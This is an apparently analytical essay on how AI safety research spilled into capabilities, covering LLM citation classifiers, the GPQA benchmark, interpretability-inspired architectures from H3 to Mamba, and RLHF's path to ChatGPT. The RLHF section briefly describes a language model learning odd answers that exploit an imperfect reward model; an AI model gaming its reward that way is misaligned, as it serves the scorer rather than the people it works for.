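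Invented references do little harm to a citation trace, because they don't match any paper in the seed set. Citations of real papers that a model suggested and no author read do more harm, because they look exactly like other citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language processing papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those originally cited. The models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may choose differently.

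If authors accept such suggestions, well-known safety papers will collect extra citations from people who never opened them. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that famous papers receive more meaningful citations, but their data come from papers published in 2015, so the finding may no longer hold as strongly. In 12.5% to 31% of cases where the human author had contrasted a work with their own, the models also wrote a sentence that supported it instead. An investigator could easily take such a sentence as a sign of use.

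### Can a program tell which citations are uses?

For a large trace, the investigator will probably want a language model to sort the citations. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested eight small open models on two standard sets of citations that people had labelled by purpose. Their score balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight, and a perfect result is 1. The best prompts scored 0.62 on the set with six categories and 0.76 on the set with three. Older kinds of model that they trained on labelled examples scored 0.70 and 0.85. All the models did much worse when they saw only abstracts or author names instead of the sentence containing the citation.

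Larger models may do better, but people often disagree about the right answer. In *MasterSet* (2026), experts who labelled citations in AI papers had agreement scores of only 0.46 and 0.49 on two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people picked the four most important citations in a paper, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 1.72 of them on average. But after seeing the model's suggestions, the same people said in about 21% of cases that they had overlooked an important reference.

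Agreement with human readers also doesn't guarantee agreement with the authors. For 2,295 papers, *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) asked the authors which earlier works had shaped or inspired them. A model also looked for passages that describe building on a work's ideas, framing or methods. It found such a passage for only 7.6% of the works that authors named and whose citing passages were available.

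Some of this gap comes from the model's mistakes, and "inspired" is a looser standard than "built on". But a gap this large suggests that authors often don't write down what influenced them. Reading the passage around a citation works better for finding borrowed methods, which authors usually have to describe, than for borrowed ideas.

Even a fairly accurate program can give a badly wrong total when real uses are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are real uses, and the program classifies 90% of the real uses and 90% of the other citations correctly. It would count 90 of the real uses and mistake 90 of the other citations for uses, giving a total of 180 instead of 100.

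| | Real uses | Other citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Program reports a use | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Program reports no use | 10 | 810 | 820 |

The program reports 180 uses, and half of them are false. It mislabels only a tenth of the citations that aren't uses, but there are nine times as many of those as real uses.

An investigator who knows the error rates can correct the total:

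$$\text{true share} = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

Here *r* is the share of all citations that the program reports as uses, *h* is the share of real uses that it catches, and *f* is the share of other citations that it wrongly reports as uses. In the example, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives 0.10, the true share of uses.

A small error in the estimate of *f* can change the corrected total a lot. Suppose the investigator checks 100 of the other citations by hand and finds 13 false alarms instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance. The corrected total then falls from 100 uses to about 65. Checking more citations by hand would make the estimate more precise, but it would take up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

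The errors can also change which research area appears to matter more. In the earlier invented example, areas A and B each had 120 real uses, out of 2,400 citations for A and 300 for B. The same program would count 336 uses for A and 126 for B. All of A's apparent lead would come from false alarms, because A has more citations that the program could misclassify.

### GPQA, a safety dataset that became a yardstick

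A program can correctly label a citation as a use and still mislead the investigator. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators wanted to help research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge well themselves. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), the creators hoped GPQA would help experts get truthful information from AI systems with more knowledge than the experts have.

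The questions suit that purpose because experts answer them much better than non-experts do. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports scores of 65% for experts in the subject and 34% for skilled non-experts, who spent more than half an hour on average with free use of the web. Researchers can ask a non-expert to judge an AI system's answer, perhaps after hearing arguments for and against it, and then use the known correct answer to check whether the supervision worked.

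The same difficulty made GPQA attractive as a test of AI systems. Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions on which guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the dataset came out. By November 2025, Google was reporting 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks* still described Diamond as a standard test for leading models and a useful way to tell them apart. But at a score of about 90% on 198 questions, chance alone gives a margin of roughly 4 points either way, so small differences between the best models mean little.

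Many papers therefore cite GPQA because they report a score from running it. A coding scheme with a category for using a paper's data or tools would rightly count all of these as uses. But reporting a score doesn't improve a model, so the gain *G* from that use is zero in the formula from the first section.

GPQA can still help capability research in other ways. A team might train several versions of a model and keep the training method that produced the best GPQA score. It might also use GPQA to find that its model is weak at science questions, then collect more science training data. These uses could produce gains, but GPQA's share of the credit, *D*, is probably small, because the team could have made similar choices with another difficult test. The share would be larger if GPQA had revealed a weakness that no other test available at the time could detect.

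A reader usually can't tell from a citation to GPQA whether a team used the test to guide its training or only ran it once at the end, because both kinds of team may publish the same table of scores. A citation trace should therefore count evaluation as a separate category. The investigator could then move a paper into the capability uses only if it describes a decision that depended on the score, such as a choice between two training methods.

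## Did interpretability papers lead to better model designs?

Interpretability research helped some developers design new models. In December 2022, a Stanford group used an Anthropic paper on induction heads to find a weakness in a lower-compute alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The group then built a layer called H3 that fixed much of the weakness. Newer designs soon outperformed H3, but some models that companies released in 2025 still use parts of its design.

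### What an induction head does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A Transformer has components called attention heads. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights.

An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a sequence that has already appeared in its input. Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Quill and later mentions "Ada" again. The model can't have memorised this surname in training. But a head in an earlier layer has given each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" carries a record of "Ada". The induction head matches the new "Ada" with that record, gives "Quill" a high weight and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

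Anthropic researchers described this two-head mechanism in very small models in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that it explains most in-context learning, a model's ability to use its input to make better predictions without changing its weights. The paper measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. Across 34 models, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. Switching off the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

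For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called it "preliminary and indirect". Later work supports their claim in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads cut accuracy on an artificial sequence task to chance level in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

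Olsson and colleagues' work counts as a safety paper by its stated aim, which was to help researchers fix safety problems and anticipate new ones by understanding a model's internal computations. Their account suggested a simple test that any new design should pass, though they did not propose a better model.

### How H3 used the idea

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every earlier one. An input of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and an input ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. While generating text, the model must also store data for every earlier token.

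A state space model avoids this by summarising everything so far in a state of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here *u* is the input at position *i*, *x* is the state and *y* is the output. Training learns the matrices *A* to *D*. Because these matrices stay the same at every position, a program can process the whole input with a fast Fourier transform, using computation proportional to *N* log *N* for *N* tokens. An input ten times as long then needs about 13 times as much computation instead of 100 times. In 2022, however, state space models still predicted text worse than Transformers.

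To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the induction task, a special marker appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several letter-number pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and must then give the number paired with one of the letters. Guessing would score 5% on the first task and 25% on the second.

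Fu and colleagues also trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Layer type | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
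| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models were poor at remembering what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens far apart. They designed H3 to do both:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

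*Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned transformations of the input, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose the input contains "a 3" and later another "a". When the layer reaches "3", the shift part supplies the previous token, and because that token is "a", the first multiplication lets "3" through. The diagonal part keeps "3" in memory until the second "a" arrives, when multiplication by *Q* passes it to the output.

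Fu and colleagues explicitly credit Anthropic's paper by Olsson and colleagues with inspiring their tasks. They may have borrowed part of the solution too, since H3's shift part does much the same job as the first head in the induction mechanism, which records the previous token. But they say the layer itself was inspired by linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less compute.

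The last column of the table suggests that H3's practical gain was small. H3 alone was still slightly worse than a Transformer, so the version worth using was a hybrid that kept two attention layers. This hybrid beat the Transformer by 1.0 perplexity points, only 0.2 more than the same hybrid with the older Gated State Spaces layer.

A hybrid H3 model with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. That speed comes from the fixed-size state, which older state space models also had. Fu and colleagues sped up training with a separate algorithm that was not based on induction heads.

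### Hyena, and a harder look at recall

Fu, Dao and their senior colleague Christopher Ré also worked on H3's successor, described in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). It replaces attention with two alternating steps. A long convolution uses learned weights to mix information from across the whole input, and a gate multiplies the result by another transformation of the input. H3 is a special case with two such rounds. The amount of computation again grows roughly as *N* log *N*.

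In the Hyena paper, Poli and colleagues describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", citing both Anthropic papers among others. In the blog post announcing Hyena, they write that the work "would not have been possible without" such research. In the same sentence, they give equal credit to advances in long-sequence models, including H3, and to better ways of constructing convolutions.

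Hyena Hierarchy also made the recall test harder by using much longer inputs and more distinct tokens. At 30,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100% and H3 scored 8.4%. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 perplexity points of a GPT-style Transformer while using about 18% less computation in training. Hyena layers ran twice as fast as well-optimised attention on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but they were slower on inputs shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

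Some of the same researchers then found that these comparisons had been too favourable. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, with a stronger version of the Transformer as the baseline. With about 360 million parameters, the Transformer reached a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3.

On average, 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between Transformers and designs of this kind. These tokens completed a fairly rare pair that had appeared earlier in the input, such as "Quill" in the second "Ada Quill". On these tokens, a Transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

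H3 and Hyena had therefore passed tests inspired by interpretability while still lacking much of the ability the tests were supposed to measure. Arora and colleagues explain that the tests asked for one item per input, always at the same position, and usually used fewer than 50 distinct tokens, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances. They found the problem by checking where models made mistakes on real text, without examining any attention heads, and built a new test with several questions per input.

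Their link to Anthropic is a shared recall test and a citation of the two Anthropic papers for the claim that recall predicts in-context learning. They say that designers adopted recall tests as a result, but also that associative recall has a long history in machine learning, with examples from 1969 and 2014.

### From Based to released models

The group used the new test to design its next model. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Based, which combines two existing components, exact attention over the most recent 64 tokens and linear attention over the whole input. Based is linked to induction heads through a shared test, two steps removed from Anthropic's paper.

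Based generated text up to 24 times as fast as a Transformer with optimised attention. At about 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 7.43, slightly better than the 7.48 of Mamba, a state space model, but worse than the Transformer's 7.26. The models differed much more in recall. On a task that tested extracting facts from documents, Based scored 24%, Mamba 13% and the Transformer 73%.

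Arora and colleagues also proved that any model with a running state can solve the multi-question test perfectly only if that state grows in proportion to the input. A layer with a fixed-size memory therefore can't recall everything from an arbitrarily long input, which is a good reason to keep some attention.

Gated linear attention has a weaker link to interpretability research. In *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) took linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the input, and added a gate that controls how much of the summary to forget at each token. They trace the idea to the forget gates of recurrent networks from the 1990s. The connection to interpretability research is at most a shared kind of test, since they report good results on tasks that need a lot of recall.

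The most direct descendant among released models is StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that Together AI and the Stanford group built from Transformer and Hyena components. According to *Architectures for longer sequences and efficient inference*, it trained more than 10% faster than an optimised Transformer on inputs of 32,000 tokens and more than 50% faster at 131,000. It also needed half as much memory to store earlier tokens.

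A more influential example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. Dao was also a lead author of H3. Gu and Dao simplified H3's layer and made the state update depend on the content of each token, which was Mamba's main new idea. They argued for this change using two artificial tasks, including an induction task for which they cite Olsson and colleagues.

Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, is in commercial use. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, combine a few attention layers with many Mamba-2 layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet, which the gated linear attention paper's first author developed with two colleagues to improve on Mamba-2. Some 2025 hybrids therefore descend from H3 through several redesigns.

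Mixing attention with layers that need less compute doesn't by itself show that a model design descends from interpretability research. According to Poli and colleagues, the models in a Gated State Spaces paper from earlier in 2022 already needed some attention layers to match Transformers. The stated reasons for using hybrids have also changed. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the developers of the open model Olmo Hybrid argue that hybrids can learn more kinds of function than Transformers and do better on benchmarks and long inputs. Their argument about what hybrids can learn doesn't depend on induction heads, though the layers they recommend might.

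### Did the advance last?

H3 became the standard example in an argument over whether interpretability research speeds up AI. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presented H3 as the first real instance of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post predicted that designs like H3 and Hyena would probably not become the state of the art, but took H3 as proof that understanding a system better can also help people improve it.

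Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of those advances he knew of had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs built on human insight. Chan added that because so few advances last, a single case is weak evidence about the overall risk, but that one that did last could have a very large effect. He concluded that H3 should barely change anyone's mind in either direction.

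Results from the following months supported Chan's view of H3 and Hyena. The *Zoology* retest appeared that December, and in the Based paper, H3 had a perplexity of 10.60 at about 360 million parameters, worse than the Transformer's 8.39 and Mamba's 8.64. Chan's broader claim has held up less well. Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba have since released hybrid models that keep some attention layers and replace others with more efficient ones derived partly from this line of work, so at least one of its products survived scaling. The companies adopted these layers mainly to save computation and memory, so the lasting gain is mostly in efficiency.

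Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models", and names Based and H3 as examples. He wrote the piece for a meeting of interpretability researchers and urges them to produce more such successes, so he is using these examples to argue for the field.

The claim that interpretability papers led to better model designs is accurate for H3 if "better" means better than earlier state space models, which H3 improved on by at least 3 perplexity points. The claim is less convincing for Based, because much of its design came from the later finding that models with good scores on the original tests still failed at recall in real text.

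Potts also lists register tokens, extra blank tokens that give an image model somewhere to store intermediate results. Researchers added them after noticing odd patterns inside such models. This is a gain from interpretability in a broad sense, but the researchers were trying to build better image models, so it isn't a side effect of safety work. The same is true of another example, a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers, which its inventors used to improve a classifier.

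Potts counters the Bitter Lesson by pointing out that insight can lead to simple methods that scale well. For example, researchers studied how Transformers represent the position of each token and found better schemes, which helped make very long inputs possible. The discussion under the 2023 case study also lists position schemes as an exception to the Bitter Lesson, so the two sides mainly disagree about how often interpretability produces such exceptions.

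### How much credit does the first paper deserve?

In the published figures, the H3 hybrid beat a Transformer by 1.0 perplexity points, but only 0.2 of that came from replacing the older layer with H3. Even if nobody would have designed H3 without Anthropic's paper, the paper accounts for at most about 0.2 points of this gain.

The share that depended on the paper, *D* in the formula from the first section, was probably well below 1. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall task from a 2016 paper, and older state space models did worse than attention on it. Even if Fu and colleagues had never read the paper by Olsson and colleagues, they could have found the weakness with that task alone. Hyena's developers later exposed a weakness in H3 by making the same task harder.

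The induction task made the problem much more obvious. Gated State Spaces scored 78% on associative recall, which might have suggested that the model needed tuning, but it scored 6.8% on the induction task, barely better than guessing. Anthropic's paper also gave the group a reason to think that failing such a simple task would matter for real text.

If the paper brought H3 forward by three months, and H3 was competitive for about a year before Mamba replaced it, then *D* is 3/12 and the paper contributed a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05 perplexity points. The three months are a guess, but any figure up to a year gives a contribution between 0 and 0.2.

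Mamba has no similar limit, and its influence on products is much greater. Gu and Dao used an induction task to argue for their main idea, but they also used a second task, and Mamba's speed depends on an algorithm written for the hardware. Input-dependent gates had been common in recurrent networks for decades, so others might have added them to state space models fairly soon. Anthropic's paper therefore probably deserves a small share of the credit for Mamba, though a small share of a method in wide commercial use could easily be worth more than all of H3.

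The number of papers in the chain adds less evidence than it seems to, because several of them share authors. Ré was a senior author of the H3, Hyena, *Zoology* and Based papers, and Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. The papers' repeated references to induction heads may all go back to one group reading Anthropic's work in 2022. Scopus lists 202 citations to the H3 paper, and following them all would turn up many more designs. But the only evidence that interpretability research made the difference would still be that group's decision to use the induction task.

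## Did research on human feedback speed up commercial AI?

Research on human feedback probably sped up commercial AI, but nobody has established by how much. OpenAI's alignment researchers adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT. The path from safety research to product is therefore much clearer than it is for induction heads. People disagree about how long OpenAI and its competitors would have taken to build something similar without that research. In early 2023, two well-informed people estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. One said 1 to 4 weeks, and the other said 8 to 16 weeks.

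### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Early work on RLHF used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The agent learned from these choices to play Atari games without access to the games' scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

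Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, with the stated aim of making AI safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he writes that he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected problems once people could no longer judge the results properly, but he wanted a basic version working first so that researchers could study those problems in real systems.

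A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. In 2020 the team used human feedback to train models that summarise text, and Christiano recalls polishing the result until it seemed ready for production. Some of his colleagues then began to apply it to OpenAI's products.

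Their work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), includes the sentence "This is the first application of our alignment research to our product." A *Fortune* article published the same day, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), also treated it as alignment news. The safety label was therefore already in use at the time.

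ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI trained it with much the same method, this time on conversations. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record.

Developers still train models on human preferences, but this is now one step among several. Other AI models supply much of the feedback that people used to give. For mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code.

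### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had submitted. The team then used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This is supervised training, because the model learns from examples of what it should write.

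In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is a quick way to collect comparisons. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores predict which of two answers, A or B, a person would prefer:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

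If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of the training, and the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

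The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to get higher scores. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model could learn to write strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first stage:

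$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The fraction compares the current model's probability of giving that answer with the first-stage model's, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3*β* points.

The 2023 dispute was largely about the third stage. The first stage needs no rankings, and many groups were already training models on written examples.

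### What people preferred, and what it cost

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. One published example shows how a much smaller model could give better answers. When the team asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments. The large InstructGPT model wrote the story. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, where one writing assignment often follows another.

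The next table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model. All the alternatives are versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Alternative | Share of comparisons in which people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that shows it how to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after the first stage only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks with instructions | 78% |
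| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

People hired by OpenAI made these judgements, mostly on prompts from its own customers. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether this favoured their model. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and so did people who judged answers to prompts customers had written for the original GPT-3.

The gain was almost entirely in usefulness to the customer. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing power used to build GPT-3. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on several tests. InstructGPT is therefore a very large externality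 if "capability" means getting what one wants from the system, but at most a small one if it means skill at tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was at that point more cost-effective than training larger ones. But most of the comparison behind that conclusion is with GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so the gains attributed to RLHF include some that the first stage of training would have produced without reinforcement learning.

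### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet important to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused by this. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success.

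Habryka's claim about the difference is wrong as stated, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a considerably stronger model than the GPT-3 of 2020. Christiano pointed this out and gave three other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it very easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

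The best public test of this compares two models that OpenAI sold through its API: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, trained with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another participant noted that OpenAI generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so text-davinci-003 may also have had better data, and RLHF may account for only part of the improvement.

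InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the first-stage model looks less modest, but a win rate measures how often people prefer a model's answers, not how much better they are. A model whose answers are always slightly clearer could win three quarters of comparisons and bring in hardly any more revenue.

In both comparisons, the baseline model was itself built using human ratings as well as written examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained several versions of their supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on answers that human reviewers had rated highest. The comparisons can therefore indicate what the reinforcement learning step added, but they probably understate what research on human feedback added as a whole.

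OpenAI said in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that the models in its API used the same feedback data but a "slightly different training method" from the published one. Text-davinci-002, which came later, did not use PPO either, so the reinforcement learning step may have reached OpenAI's main text models only in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT. By then, customers had been paying for many months for models trained on human feedback in a broader sense, and those models had not caused excitement comparable to ChatGPT's. This supports Christiano's view that the chat interface mattered a lot.

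Habryka's better argument was that RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from saying offensive or controversial things, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. Writing enough good examples to prevent every kind of bad answer would have been much harder. Another participant suggested that supervised training and RLHF might differ only modestly in producing good answers but more in preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people could easily care more about preventing bad answers. The win rates barely measure how well a model avoids them, because contractors compared answers to ordinary requests and weren't trying to provoke the model.

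### Would somebody else have built it?

ChatGPT may have needed RLHF, but the early research had little effect on its timing if another team would have developed the method by 2022 anyway. Christiano thought somebody would have. He said he had always expected RLHF to be developed, and that his team had worked on it before it mattered commercially. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He expected that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done this "or something else equally good" in any case.

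Habryka was unimpressed by the example because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no ties to Christiano's group, but the only other team he knew of was at Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also took the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a sign that companies weren't racing to build a system like ChatGPT. The delay was nearly two and a half years, not the year and a half he cited, which strengthens his argument.

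DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, but a senior member of the Sparrow team, Irving, had led OpenAI's first language project of this kind. All three companies therefore had people from the same small group, which fits Richard Ngo's claim that the "someone else" who would have taken the step was usually another alignment researcher.

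The instruction datasets in the table are better evidence for Christiano's view. Google built FLAN, and a large collaboration of outside researchers built T0. Both appeared in 2021, and neither used human preferences, so at least two groups were already teaching language models to follow instructions by supervised training alone. Models trained on these datasets did worse on prompts from OpenAI's customers, but Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because the tasks differed from what customers wanted. Classification and question answering dominated the academic datasets but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company with customers could have collected more suitable examples without inventing a new training method.

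The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway could also weaken the case for doing the research. One participant argued that, if the claim is true, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety either. Habryka thought people could hardly now defend their RLHF work as inevitable, since he remembered the same people arguing that it was valuable because it might not otherwise happen.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner is worth a lot even if it would have happened eventually. This is consistent if the benefit to safety research and the speedup of commercial AI depend on different dates. Suppose OpenAI had a working method in 2020, others would have had one in 2022, and no chatbot could have succeeded before late 2022 because the underlying models were too weak. Safety researchers then gain two years to study the method, and commercial chatbots arrive no sooner. If others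 would have needed until 2024, safety researchers gain four years, but ChatGPT also arrives up to two years sooner.

Christiano acknowledged that the head start from RLHF helped safety researchers less than he had hoped. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for better models.

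### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment across the AI industry, a figure separate from Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that about half of it could vary from year to year. He attributed half of that variation to how well products did, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to have added $10 billion.

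Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI should also be credited with large amounts, and he thought the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because independent factors pushing investment up or down partly cancel out. Their typical combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred factors that each move investment by $10 billion would together typically move it by only $100 billion. He had also been using a narrower definition of AI investment, and was probably happy to accept the $10 billion under Habryka's definition.

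The two therefore agreed on the amount of extra money but disagreed about how much it sped up progress. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more spending would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would add less than a week, since extra money usually buys less progress than the money before it. He guessed one to two weeks for a lasting increase. Overall, he estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up progress by one to four weeks.

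Habryka thought the $10 billion would do more damage than typical AI investment, most of which goes into applications. He expected much of this money to go directly towards building more general AI, and therefore guessed that it would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft, and he expected the first investments to attract more. He didn't publish every step of his calculation, but the table gives a rough reconstruction, starting from Christiano's conversion of money into time.

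| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| As a share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Time gained if the money is of average effect | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Multiplier for money aimed at general AI | 1 | 3–5 |
| Time gained after the multiplier | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Left over for racing, follow-on investment and other effects | 0–2 weeks | about 5–6 weeks |
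| Final estimate | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The multiplier and the race account for the whole gap, and both are guesses. Habryka said he had "huge uncertainty" about the number behind his multiplier. The multiplier also depends on what one counts as AI investment. Another participant thought a total of $200 billion to $500 billion was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. $10 billion would be 20% of that smaller total. But the smaller total leaves out much of the less relevant spending, so anyone who uses it should also use a smaller multiplier to avoid counting the same consideration twice.

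Neither estimate explicitly accounts for replaceability, although Christiano called it "a huge correction term". He suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward and by how long. He thought ChatGPT mattered because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If investors would have reacted the same way then, ChatGPT caused only three and a half months of extra spending, or about $2.9 billion at $10 billion a year.

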